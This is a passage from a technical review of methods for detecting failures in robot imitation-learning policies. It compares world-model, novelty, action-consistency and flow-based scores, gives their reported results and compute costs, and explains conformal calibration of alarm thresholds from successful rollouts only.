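All the observation scores above are computed from each moment mostly on its own. A world model predicts what the robot will observe next, so it can be used to score how events unfold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) trains one on successful recordings only. An existing video encoder compresses the camera images, and a small network takes the recent images, robot states and actions and predicts the next compressed image. For each number in that image, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The novelty score is the average standard deviation, which should be higher in situations absent from the training recordings.

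The test of world-model uncertainty used a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre, with a technician steering from more than 7,000 miles away. The usual failure was a dropped cable. World-model uncertainty correctly classified 92.0% of the test recordings, compared with 89.3% for logpZO, 66.4% for a nearest-neighbour score and 48.6% for a version of PCA with k-means. It used about a twentieth as many trainable parameters as logpZO.

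However, the test set had only seven successes and nine failures, so each recording accounts for 6.25 percentage points, more than twice the gap to logpZO. The averages come from 32 random splits of the same few successes, which add no new evidence. A person was also controlling the robot, and a learned policy may fail in other ways.

In one failed recording, the uncertainty score was low while the grippers were empty and rose when they approached a cable. It was also high during three grasp attempts that the operator broke off, which were not failures but were rare in the training data. The score climbed quickly before the robot dropped the cable, then returned to normal once the cable had fallen out of view, because the scene again looked like an ordinary scene with empty grippers. A system that checked only the current score would have treated the failure as over.

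A larger test found that uncertainty was a poor signal of failure. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, collected 320 failures and 80 successes from surgical robots picking up needles, placing rings, pulling back tissue and inserting a tube. Their adapted version of Ward and colleagues' score drew 16 predictions of the next view and measured how much they varied. It caught only 4.1% of failures using a camera at the robot's wrist and 1.6% using a fixed camera. This version used a different world model and method of estimating uncertainty, so the result does not directly contradict the cable study. Still, there is good reason to expect such a score to miss failures, because predictions can agree with one another and be wrong. If a gripper seems to hold a needle firmly, the model may consistently predict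 that the needle will stay there, so its uncertainty stays low even if the needle then falls.

Huang and colleagues got much better results by scoring what actually happened. Their world model is a flow that maps between noise and the features of a view a few steps ahead, given four earlier views and the four actions commanded since. Once the robot records that view, the program runs the flow backwards from it and uses the squared length of the resulting noise as the score. The method resembles logpZO, but it tests whether the view is a normal continuation of what came before. Using the wrist camera, it caught 95.6% of failures and raised an alarm in 2.5% of successes. logpZO caught 61.9% of failures with the same false alarm rate.

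The biggest differences came in failures where no single image looked odd. When the robot drifted sideways while carrying a ring, the new score caught all 20 cases and logpZO caught none. When the wrist camera froze, logpZO caught only one case in 10, because the repeated image still showed a normal scene, while the new score caught nine in 10. Without the commanded actions, the new score caught only two in 10, presumably because an unchanging image is suspicious only if the robot should be moving.

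The camera position mattered a great deal, however. From the fixed camera, the score caught 46.2% of failures. When the needle started in an unusual place, the score from that camera caught three of 20 cases, while logpZO caught 19. A view can follow normally from earlier ones even when those were already strange. The researchers had also staged 230 of the 320 failures. From the wrist camera, the score caught 98.7% of the staged failures but 87.8% of those the policies produced on their own.

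### Following the objects

A score can also leave out most of the image. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation program to outline the objects in a task and covers each outline with a grid of points. Its model learns how these points normally move, given the robot's state and the written instruction, so the background doesn't directly affect the score.

The model is a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps that turns data into Gaussian noise. Let *x* be the object points over a short window, *c* the robot state and instruction, and *z* the result after *K* steps. Then

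log *p*(*x* | *c*) = log *p*(*z* | *c*) + Σᵢ log |det *J*ᵢ|,

where *J*ᵢ, the matrix of derivatives of step *i*, shows how much that step stretches or squeezes the data. The steps have a form that makes these determinants easy to calculate, so the density is exact, unlike the estimates in lopO. The first term on the right is a constant minus half the squared distance from *z* to a centre that depends on the instruction. The novelty score is −log *p*(*x* | *c*).

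Zhou and colleagues tested this in simulation with three kinds of mistake: a gripper that stayed open when it should have closed, an object that slipped from the gripper, and a book carried toward the wrong compartment. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random moment after the mistake scores higher than a random moment before it. RC-NF averaged 0.931, compared with 0.718 for FAIL-Detect's flow score and 0.850 for GPT-5, which judged the images directly.

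Removing the robot's state from the model lowered the AUC for the open-gripper anomaly from 0.931 to 0.633, because an untouched object looks normal to anyone who does not know that the gripper should be holding it. Removing the instruction lowered the AUC for the wrong-compartment anomaly from 0.968 to 0.814, because moving a book to the left is familiar behaviour and is wrong only if the instruction was to put it at the back. Every anomaly in this benchmark is a mistake, so the results do not show whether harmless changes would also raise alarms.

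### Why unfamiliar does not mean failing

A novelty score can raise alarms for harmless novelty and miss failures in familiar-looking scenes. *EqC* (2026) therefore separates novelty from failure in its task definition. A good policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene, in which case a takeover only interrupts it. Rollouts in ordinary conditions can still fail because an object slips, something blocks the camera's view or small control errors build up. For these reasons, the study labels rollouts only by whether the task succeeded.

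Unusual conditions don't always make a policy fail. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, bumping the camera lowered the flow-matching policy's success rate from 98% to 84% on the can task and from 77% to 53% on the assembly task. A perfect detector of camera bumps would have raised an alarm in every rollout with the bumped camera, and 84% of its alarms on the can task would have been false. FAIL-Detect's scores did better, and thresholds set in ordinary conditions still worked well in simulation after the bump.

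On the real robot, with thresholds set from ordinary scenes, most scores raised too many alarms when the starting scene changed. In some cases, almost every success triggered one. Yet a flow-matching policy still cleaned up the spill in 76% of 50 rollouts with the green towel. Xu and colleagues point out that many successes in the changed scenes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. That may be true in some kitchens or factories, but counting those successes as failures changes the definition of failure after the test.

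In Bayes' rule, the evidence for failure is the ratio P(*x* | *F*) / P(*x* | *S*), and a model fitted only to successes estimates only the denominator. Its score would rank observations correctly if failures were spread evenly over everything the robot might see, because the numerator would then be constant. But real failures often look similar to successes, as a slightly tilted nut does to a straight one. A green towel may also be rare in both successful and failed rollouts, in which case its novelty is little evidence of either outcome.

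Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this argument more generally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They say that feature-based scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it comes from a different source. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely above chance. The network had learned to tell cats from vehicles, which did not require the features that separate cats from dogs. An image encoder trained as part of a robot policy may have the same weakness, because choosing the next action does not always require noticing a slight tilt.

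Using too many features can also make a novelty score less accurate. On image classifiers trained on a large photo collection, Li and colleagues raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful feature directions. They needed the unfamiliar images they wanted to detect to choose those directions, and the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images worked badly on others. A robotics team with no recorded failures therefore cannot select features this way.

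A better model of the successes does not necessarily help either. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a Gaussian model fit the familiar data worse, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images. One reason is that a probability density depends on how the features are scaled, while the ratio in Bayes' rule does not. Their experiments used image and text classifiers, not robots. They also tested only whether an input is out-of-distribution, which is easier to determine than whether a robot is about to fail, and even perfect detection of such inputs would not be enough to predict failure.

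Testing can hide the gap if every failure happens under a changed camera or with a new towel and every success happens in the usual scene, because a detector of the change will then look like an excellent failure predictor. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore argues for testing on kinds of visual change that were absent from training, to check whether a monitor has learned to recognise failure or only the change. Successes in unfamiliar scenes are just as necessary for measuring the false alarms that matter most.

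### Separating harmless anomalies from failures

Scoring only what matters to the task can narrow the gap. Schneider and colleagues use RND to compute a separate score for each pair of objects, such as the gripper and the cup or the cup and the bowl. Before deployment, a vision-language model compares moments from the demonstrations and judges which pairs matter more at each stage. The policy learns to predict these judgments, so the large model does not have to run while the robot works. A pair can raise an alarm only if its predicted importance is above 0.5.

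The full method reached 73.4% balanced accuracy on the 178 rollouts, catching 58.5% of failures and raising an alarm in 11.6% of successes. Without the importance filter, it caught 85.9% of failures but raised an alarm in 69.8% of successes. Small errors in an object's position could still fall within the normal range, and on the task of placing an object in a bowl, the full method caught only a third of failures, with no false alarms.

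Another approach is to treat a high novelty score as a provisional alarm, then check whether the novelty matters. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) does this with a system called FIDeL. FIDeL divides each image into patches and stores the mean and standard deviation of every feature for each patch at each moment of the demonstrations. To score a new image, it finds the moment and arrangement of patches that match the image best, then computes a diagonal Mahalanobis distance from the stored statistics. This matching allows for a robot that works faster or slower than the demonstrator.

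If enough patches look abnormal, a vision-language model (Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters) receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration and a heatmap of the suspicious area. It then assesses whether the anomaly is harmless, such as someone walking past in the background, or a failure, such as a spilled cup.

To test this, Rolland and colleagues built BotFails, a dataset of 10 tasks that a person performed by remotely controlling a robot arm. Six are household tasks, such as making coffee and sorting groceries, and four are industrial, such as sorting screws and measuring voltage. Unlike many earlier tests, BotFails includes both failures and harmless anomalies. FIDeL's score detected abnormal images, whether or not they showed a real failure, with an AUC of 0.705, compared with 0.652 for logpZO. The gain was larger when only real failures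 counted, and the full system, with its filter, was 17.38% more accurate than existing methods.

They also recorded a learned policy doing a soldering task. When they stopped counting alarms on harmless anomalies as correct, the share of normal images that FIDeL's unfiltered detector did not flag fell by 23%. With the filter, the system caught 85.8% of failures and did not flag 74.8% of the other images. These rates are for single images, so if a quarter of normal images still trigger alarms, nearly every long rollout will contain false alarms unless the program waits for several flagged images in a row before raising one.

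The filter can only cancel alarms. It wrongly cancelled a few correct ones in the soldering task, and it cannot catch a failure that the novelty score missed. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to press buttons in a certain order. If it presses the right buttons in the wrong order, each image can match some moment in a demonstration, and FIDeL then passes nothing to the vision-language model.

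## Warning signs in the actions of diffusion and flow-matching policies

A novelty score can show that a scene looks odd, but what happens next depends on the policy's actions. Those actions contain their own warning signs, which a program can detect without any recorded failures. One sign is how much an action chunk depends on the random noise it started from. Almost every noise sample leads to the same motion when the situation is familiar and has one good next move, but different samples may lead to very different motions when the situation is unfamiliar.

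### Spread across sampled chunks

The simplest check is to measure the variance among many action chunks sampled for the same observation, but this variance can also be high when the policy has two good routes around an obstacle. Suppose a program samples 32 chunks and compares where each would put the gripper one second later. The table gives the standard deviation of the sideways positions and their entropy, which measures how evenly the chunks are spread across 2 cm wide cells.

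| The 32 chunks | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All pass 10 cm to the left | 0 cm | 0 bits |
| Half pass 10 cm to the left, half 10 cm to the right | 10 cm | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly from 10 cm left to 10 cm right | About 6 cm | About 3.3 bits |

The policy in the last row steers some chunks straight into the obstacle, yet its standard deviation is lower than that of the policy with two good routes. Entropy ranks the two policies correctly. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) shows the same problem in a small navigation example with two routes around a circle. Several separately trained policies disagreed about the action where the routes divided, even though the training data covered that spot.

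Römer and colleagues therefore use action-chunk entropy (ACE), which they calculate as follows:

1. The policy generates a batch of chunks for the current observation, between 30 and 256 in their tests.
2. For each future step *i* in the chunk, a program divides the space around the predicted gripper positions into cells. The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range of motion in successful rollouts.
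3. If a share *p*ᵢ꜀ of the chunks falls in cell *c*, the entropy of that step is *E*ᵢ = −Σ꜀ *p*ᵢ꜀ log₂ *p*ᵢ꜀.
4. The program adds up *E*ᵢ over the chunk, then adds up the results over a sliding window of recent decisions.

Treating each step separately keeps the number of cells manageable, but the score depends heavily on the cell size. With 32 chunks, the entropy of one step cannot exceed log₂ 32, or 5 bits. If the cells are too small, nearly identical motions land in different cells and the score approaches this maximum in every situation. When Seligmann and colleagues applied ACE to two vision-language-action models on a real robot, one model needed cells 50 times as large as the other's, relative to the range of motion.

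Inconsistent demonstrations also weaken the score. If people performed the task in many slightly different ways, even successful rollouts have high entropy, which raises the alarm threshold. The score uses only the gripper's position, so it stays low if the policy's sampled actions differ only in when the gripper closes.

### Disagreement between overlapping chunks

Consecutive chunks usually overlap. If a chunk has *H* steps and the robot executes *R* of them before planning again, the last *H* − *R* steps of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first *H* − *R* steps of the new one. A policy that keeps changing its plan will produce chunks with different actions for those moments.

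Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, turned this into a score called STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. Two single chunks may differ by chance, so the program draws a batch of chunks at every decision and compares whole batches:

η = Σ *D*(old batch, new batch),

where the sum covers all decisions so far and *D* measures the difference over the shared moments. A common choice for *D* is based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity *k* that is near 1 for two almost identical motions and near 0 for very different ones. If *x* and *x*′ come from the old batch and *y* and *y*′ from the new one,

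MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If all the old chunks pass an obstacle on the left and all the new ones pass it on the right, MMD² is about 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A policy that keeps switching sides therefore builds up a high score quickly.

However, the score also rises when a policy makes a harmless choice. Suppose half the old chunks go left and half go right. The robot then moves slightly left, and all the new chunks go left. MMD² is about 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. Römer and colleagues blame this effect for STAC's poor results on tasks with several valid solutions. STAC detected 9% of failures when a robot sorted blocks and 35% when it stacked them, compared with 76% and 84% for ACE. ACE also raised far more false alarms, so its lead in balanced accuracy was smaller, at 65% to 48% for sorting and 73% to 66% for stacking.

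The running total also grows with time even when nothing is wrong, so it partly measures elapsed time. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores over the whole rollout delayed alarms considerably and worked best on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes.

Seligmann and colleagues' action chunk consistency (ACC) needs only one chunk per decision. It compares the unexecuted end of the previous chunk, *a*, with the start of the new one, *b*:

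ACC = (1/*D*) Σ_d (1/*v*_d) × [1/(*H* − *R*)] Σᵢ |*a*_{R+i,d} − *b*_{i,d}|.

Here *D* is the number of directions, normally the gripper's three coordinates, and *v*_d is the distance that the overlapping part of the new chunk covers in direction *d*. Dividing by *v*_d makes a mismatch count for more during slow, precise work. In one direction, a constant mismatch of 1 cm scores 0.5 if the gripper moves 2 cm but only 0.05 if it moves 20 cm. A minimum value for *v*_d keeps the score from shooting up when the robot is almost still.

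Good policies also change plans occasionally, so the program smooths the score. Each new value is 90% of the previous smoothed value plus 10% of the latest measurement. But smoothing delays the response. If the disagreement jumps to a new level and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven decisions to rise by half that amount, or 70 robot actions when each decision covers 10.

### The policy's own training loss

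Diff-DAgger, by Lee and colleagues, is a form of DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which an expert takes over when the policy gets into trouble and the corrections become new training data. Someone normally has to watch the robot to decide when to step in. Diff-DAgger instead requests help automatically, based on the error that the diffusion policy minimised during training.

After the policy generates a chunk *a* for the observation *o*, the program makes 512 copies and adds random noise ε to each at a random noise level *t*. The policy's network then makes its usual prediction for every copy, and the score is the average squared error:

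*L*(*o*, *a*) = average of ‖*f*(ε, *a*, *t*) − *f*_θ(*o*, √α_t *a* + √(1 − α_t) ε, *t*)‖².

Here *f* is the correct answer, *f*_θ is the network's prediction, and α_t sets how much of the chunk remains at noise level *t*. If the demonstrations included routes around both sides of an obstacle, the network was trained to restore chunks from both, so either route can have a low loss. Its predictions are usually worse in an unfamiliar scene. The robot asks for help when the loss exceeds a high percentile (usually the 99th) of the losses on the training data, either at a single decision or at two in a row.

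Lee and colleagues tested Diff-DAgger on 100 simulated rollouts per task, using policies that succeeded about half the time. It caught 88% of failures in stacking cubes, 83% in pushing a T-shaped block and 68% in plugging in a charger. In the same three tasks, it raised no alarm in 77%, 92% and 82% of successful rollouts. A monitor based on the variance among five policies caught only 22% of the charger failures. In one charger rollout, Diff-DAgger triggered a request for help after 9.1 seconds, when the charger slipped in the gripper. The variance monitor never triggered one, and the rollout timed out after 25 seconds.

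The loss can still rise when there are two correct answers. In another version of the pushing task, one expert turned the block clockwise and the other counterclockwise. Diff-DAgger caught every failure but left only 52% of successes unflagged, down from 92% with one expert. The researchers had also lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile, which may explain much of the drop. But two routes should raise the loss somewhat, because at high noise levels a copy barely shows which route it came from, so the network's best prediction is an average of the two. With the training target that Lee and colleagues used, this averaging leaves an error even if the network has learned both routes perfectly.

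The method worked well for choosing demonstrations. With camera input, the final charger policy succeeded in 84% of rollouts, compared with 49% for a policy trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations.

### Bending of the path from noise to action

In a flow-matching policy, the steps from noise to action can themselves be informative. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, measure how much this path bends. Let *x* be the partly formed chunk at progress *s*, where *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished action), and let *m* be the average of the finished chunks that *x* could still become. The ideal velocity is

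*v* = (*m* − *x*) / (1 − *s*).

If only one chunk is right, *m* never moves and *x* travels towards it in a straight line at constant velocity. If several are possible, *m* shifts as *x* gets closer to one of them. Differentiating along the path, where *x*′ = *v*, gives

*v*′ = (*m*′ − *v*) / (1 − *s*) + (*m* − *x*) / (1 − *s*)² = *m*′ / (1 − *s*),

because the last fraction in the middle expression equals *v*/(1 − *s*). So the velocity changes only when *m* moves.

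The score, called accel, adds up the changes in velocity over the first *p* steps and divides by the average speed:

accel = *p* × Σ ‖*v*_j − *v*_{j−1}‖ / Σ ‖*v*_j‖.

A straight path at constant velocity scores 0. If the velocities over four steps are (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), the score is 0.88. The policy already computes these velocities, so the score needs no extra network runs. For failure detection, Rao and colleagues leave out the last step, because small errors become very large when 1 − *s* is close to zero.

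They compared accel with the spread among resampled chunks in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.83 for the full path, and between 0.59 and 0.84 for whichever starting portion of the path worked best in each combination. But they measured spread as the distance between chunks, which is also large when there are two good routes. On their obstacle course, accel rose where the policy had several plausible ways through, so accel alone cannot separate a harmless choice from confusion. The alarm rule helps by accumulating only the part of the score that exceeds a threshold, which is the score's normal level in successful rollouts plus a margin. A brief spike therefore often fades without an alarm.

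### What the signals cost to compute

Seligmann and colleagues combine ACC with another signal that takes little compute, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD). LLMD measures the Mahalanobis distance of the features just before the policy's final layer, using a separate mean and covariance for each position in the chunk, and takes the largest distance as the score. These features normally vary with the starting noise, so the program uses the same noise array every time. LLMD also requires the data used to fine-tune the policy, and preparing the statistics took a little over an hour for one task.

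The following table compares how much computation the methods need for a flow-matching policy that takes 10 steps to generate a chunk. It assumes 32 samples for methods that need several. A pass is one run of the action-generating network on one chunk.

| Signal | Work at each decision | Network passes |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | Generate one chunk | 10 |
| ACC or accel | Generate one chunk, then do simple arithmetic | 10 |
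| LLMD | Generate one chunk and run one pass from the fixed noise | 11 |
| Training loss | Generate one chunk and test 32 noisy copies | 42 |
| ACE or STAC | Generate 32 chunks | 320 |

A graphics processor can run many passes at once, so 320 passes take less than 32 times as long as 10. For small diffusion policies, Agia and colleagues consider the computation STAC adds negligible. For the larger vision-language-action models, Seligmann and colleagues found ACE, STAC and the training loss too slow to run in real time even with 32 samples, so they tested them on recordings. ACC and LLMD together lengthened each decision from 136 to 139 milliseconds on one model and from 77 to 78 on another. A slow monitor can also make the robot less safe by delaying its actions enough to push it into unfamiliar situations.

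### How well the signals work

Römer and colleagues' system, FIPER, combines ACE with random network distillation on the policy's image features and raises an alarm only when both scores are high. It learned from 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Task (test rollouts) | FIPER | ACE alone | logpZO | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
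| Sorting blocks, simulated (400) | 66% | 65% | 67% | 48% |
| Stacking blocks, simulated (800) | 73% | 73% | 69% | 66% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, simulated (300) | 71% | 71% | 55% | 71% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel, real (20) | 85% | 82% | 65% | 67% |
| Pushing a chair under a table, real (20) | 96% | 80% | 92% | 88% |
| Average | 78% | 74% | 69% | 68% |

FIPER's advantage is less certain than the average suggests. On the three simulated tasks, which supplied 1,500 of the 1,540 rollouts, FIPER and ACE alone both average 70%. Almost all of the benefit from adding the observation score comes from the chair task, where the share of successful rollouts without an alarm rose from 60% to 93%. The chair task had 20 test rollouts, so this increase represents about four successful rollouts.

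Seligmann and colleagues call their combination of ACC and LLMD VLA-FAIL. They tested it on six real tasks, including stacking small blocks, putting cubes in a drawer and moving a toy carrot from a pan to a pot. Two vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π0.5, performed each task, usually in around 80 rollouts, though the number ranged from 62 to 235. The researchers let every rollout run to the time limit, even after a success, so its length gave nothing away. Averaging their results over the six tasks gives these areas under the precision-recall curve:

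| Signal | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| VLA-FAIL (ACC or LLMD) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| LLMD | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Training loss | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| ACE | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Random scores | About 0.53 | About 0.43 |

ACC alone therefore did at least as well as the pair on average. With π0.5, it scored 0.99 on the kitchen task, compared with 0.74 for the pair, and 0.95 on the block task, compared with 0.81. LLMD was the weaker of the two on the kitchen task, averaging 0.62. Its score varied so much with the choice of fixed noise that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.41 to 0.82.

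The pair did better on the drawer task, raising ACC's score from 0.83 to 0.91 with X-VLA and from 0.62 to 0.68 with π0.5. LLMD also tends to react sooner because it needs no smoothing. Seligmann and colleagues found it most useful when a policy endlessly repeated the same attempt or fell back on a default motion that did not suit the scene. Such behaviour can be perfectly consistent from one chunk to the next.

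With thresholds set from 20 successful rollouts, VLA-FAIL detected every X-VLA failure in the kitchen and raised false alarms on 14% of successes. When π0.5 had to put a cup in a toy mixer, VLA-FAIL detected only 33% of failures, with no false alarms.

Rao and colleagues compared more methods, but only in simulation. They used four flow-matching models on two benchmarks and set each method's threshold to give a false alarm rate of about 10%.

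| Method | Average share of failures caught |
|---|---|
| SAFE, a classifier trained on 16 successes and 16 failures | 68% |
| accel | 66% |
| STAC | 60% |
| ACE | 55% |
| FIPER | 55% |
| Training loss | 52% |
| logpZO | 41% |
| Random network distillation | 40% |

The accel score did very well given that it needs no extra computation, though its results ranged from 40% to 87% depending on the model and benchmark. STAC's average includes a result of only 6% with π0.5 in simulated kitchens, where the robot executed each chunk to the end before planning again, so there was no overlap to compare. ACC would fail there for the same reason. FIPER did no better than ACE, which again suggests that FIPER's observation score adds little once the false alarm rates are equal. However, the researchers used their own alarm rule for every method, and it may suit some scores better than others.

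Even accel would raise mostly false alarms on a reliable policy. In the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts with 20 failures, it would catch about 13 failures and raise 98 false alarms. Rao and colleagues argue that many of their false alarms pointed to real trouble, such as a dropped object that the robot picked up again. An operator might want to know about that, but would not have needed to take over.

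The alarms typically came 18 to 34 chunks before the end of a failed rollout, but they may have come after the mistake, because failed rollouts ran until the time limit. In one example, the score jumped when a pitcher slipped from the gripper around the 21st chunk, and the alarm followed several chunks later.

### Requiring both alarms or either one

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high, which reduces false alarms. VLA-FAIL raises one when at least one of its scores is high, which reduces missed failures. The better rule depends on how sensitive each score already is.

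FIPER's two scores are very sensitive, so an alarm from one of them needs confirmation. When Römer and colleagues accepted an alarm from either score instead of requiring both, with the same type of threshold, the share of failures caught rose from 91% to 100%, but the share of successes that raised no alarm fell from 65% to 5%. At least one score was therefore high in 95% of successes, and both were high together in 35%. If nothing else changed between the two runs, the scores' separate false alarm rates must add up to at least 130%, an average of at least 65% each.

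With a stricter, constant threshold, the difference nearly disappeared. Requiring both alarms caught 59% of failures and avoided false alarms in 87% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 73%. Accepting either alarm caught 93% of failures but avoided false alarms in only 43% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 68%. VLA-FAIL's thresholds are also strict, with a target false alarm rate of 5% for each signal, so accepting either should produce false alarms in at most about 10% of successes under familiar conditions. Requiring both would prevent few false alarms and could miss many failures.

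The researchers also expect different kinds of failure. Römer and colleagues expect an unfamiliar scene to make the actions uncertain, so both scores should rise together. Seligmann and colleagues designed their signals for failures that show up in only one signal, such as jerky movements in a scene with normal features. Both can be right for different policies. But if one signal is much worse than the other, as LLMD was in the kitchen, accepting an alarm from either mostly adds the worse signal's false alarms.

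### Consistent, confident and wrong

A policy can fail without any of these warning signs. In one of Rao and colleagues' simulated kitchens, the robot was supposed to turn off a burner but turned on a different one, and accel stayed low throughout. The other signals would probably not have revealed the mistake either. If nearly every sampled chunk moves toward the same wrong knob, the entropy is low, and if each chunk continues the last, ACC and STAC are low too. Reaching for a knob is a familiar movement, so the training loss may not rise, and LLMD may stay low in a familiar kitchen.

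All of these signals measure how settled or familiar the policy's behaviour is, not whether it suits the instruction. Rao and colleagues trace the burner mistake to the part of the model that interprets the instruction, so drawing more chunks would probably have repeated it. Seligmann and colleagues report the same weakness for policies that confidently stop moving or ignore an instruction. Failures in precise tasks can be missed for a different reason. When a robot had to press a small microwave button or fit a lid on a blender, an error big enough to ruin the attempt could be too small to stand out from accel's normal variation.

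Agia and colleagues address confident failures with Sentinel, which runs STAC alongside a vision-language model. The model receives a task description, a series of camera images from the rollout so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons about whether the robot is making enough progress, then outputs "ok" or "failure". Either detector can stop the robot on its own, whereas the model in FIDeL can only cancel alarms.

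Sentinel, which raises an alarm when either of its two detectors does, caught more than 97% of the failures of diffusion policies in simulated and real tasks with mobile robots. That was 18% more than either detector caught alone, which is good evidence that they find different failures. But the catch rate doesn't measure how often Sentinel interrupted successful rollouts, and combining the detectors this way can't produce fewer false alarms than either produces alone.

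GPT-4o, the model Agia and colleagues used in 2024, was also slow. It took 14.0 seconds on average to answer, almost a quarter of a one-minute rollout. Newer models may be faster, but detecting a lack of progress still requires observing the robot for some time. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because STAC handles erratic movements, which need a quick response, while a robot that has stalled or put an object in the wrong place can usually wait. Some of these slower failures are still urgent, such as when a robot has lit the wrong burner.

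## Setting the alarm threshold without failures

Engineers still have to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. If they had recorded failures, they could test which threshold best separates failures from successes. With only successes, they can measure how high the score gets when a task goes well and set the threshold near the top of that range. Conformal prediction does this in a way that limits the false alarm rate, regardless of what the score measures or how well it predicts failure.

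### One constant threshold

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Engineers collect *n* successful rollouts that they did not use to fit the score. These are the calibration set.
2. They note the highest score in each rollout, because a single high moment is enough to raise an alarm.
3. They choose a target false alarm rate α, sort the *n* values from lowest to highest, and take the value at position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
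4. During later rollouts, the program raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds this value.

If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the calibration set, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. It lands above position *k* with probability 1 − *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most α. This holds whenever the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

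With 19 calibration rollouts and a target of 5%, *k* is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If the scores run from 2.1 to 6.8, the threshold is 6.8. A 20th successful rollout has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19, which matches the 5% target.

With 18 rollouts, *k* is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 values. Using the highest of them would give a false alarm rate of 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the 5% target. *The Importance of Being a Band* (Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, 2021) shows that for any target below 1/(*n* + 1) the method sets no limit on the score, so the program would never raise an alarm.

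| Successful rollouts | Lowest false alarm rate they support |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 49 | 2% |
| 99 | 1% |

Rounding affects the false alarm rate in small calibration sets. The ordinary 95th percentile of 20 values is the 19th smallest, which gives a false alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal formula selects the 20th, which lowers the rate to 4.8%. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, use the uncorrected percentile and therefore call their false alarm level approximate.

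Even the correct 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. A particular set of 19 rollouts may contain only low scores. The chance that the actual false alarm rate is above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 199 rollouts, the standard deviation of the actual rate falls from 4.8 percentage points to 1.5.

### A band that follows the task

Many scores rise and fall during a normal rollout, for example when the gripper closes on an object. A constant threshold has to clear the highest normal peak, so it can miss a score that is unusually high for an earlier, quieter moment. The band that Xu and colleagues use, based on the work of Diquigiovanni and colleagues, changes over time:

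1. Engineers split the successful rollouts into two groups, A and B.
2. They average the scores in group A at each time *t* to get a mean curve μ_t.
3. For each rollout *j* in group B, they find its largest deviation above the curve, *D*_j = max over *t* of (*s*_{j,t} − μ_t)/*m*_t, where *s*_{j,t} is the score and *m*_t sets the relative width of the band at each moment.
4. They sort these deviations and take the one at position *k*, calculated from the size of group B alone. Call it *h*.
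5. The threshold at time *t* is μ_t + *h m*_t.

Suppose *m*_t is always 1, the mean score is 2 while the gripper approaches and 5 during the grasp, and *h* is 1.5. The threshold is then 3.5 during the approach and 6.5 during the grasp. A score of 4 during the approach raises an alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of 6.5. Engineers can also widen the band at moments when successful rollouts differ more. The guarantee still holds because the method again reduces each rollout in group B to one number and ranks those numbers.

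Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a band. On the simulated square-nut task, this moved the average alarm from step 352 to step 119. Successful rollouts took 151 steps on average, so with the constant threshold, the average alarm came long after a successful rollout would usually have finished.

The band relies on rollouts keeping to a similar timetable. If a robot misses an object and picks it up on the second try, the rest of the rollout runs late, and the program compares its scores with the wrong part of the curve. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold instead, on the expectation that changed conditions will alter the robot's speed.

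### Ten rollouts, split in two

Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER on only 10 successful rollouts for each real task and averaged their results over ten target false alarm rates, from 1% to 10%. Ten rollouts are enough for a constant threshold only at the 10% target. The band uses some of the rollouts for its mean curve, which leaves fewer to set its width. If five go to the curve and five to the width, the lowest rate the band can support is 16.7%, which is above all ten targets. Even with nine rollouts for the width, it could support only the 10% target.

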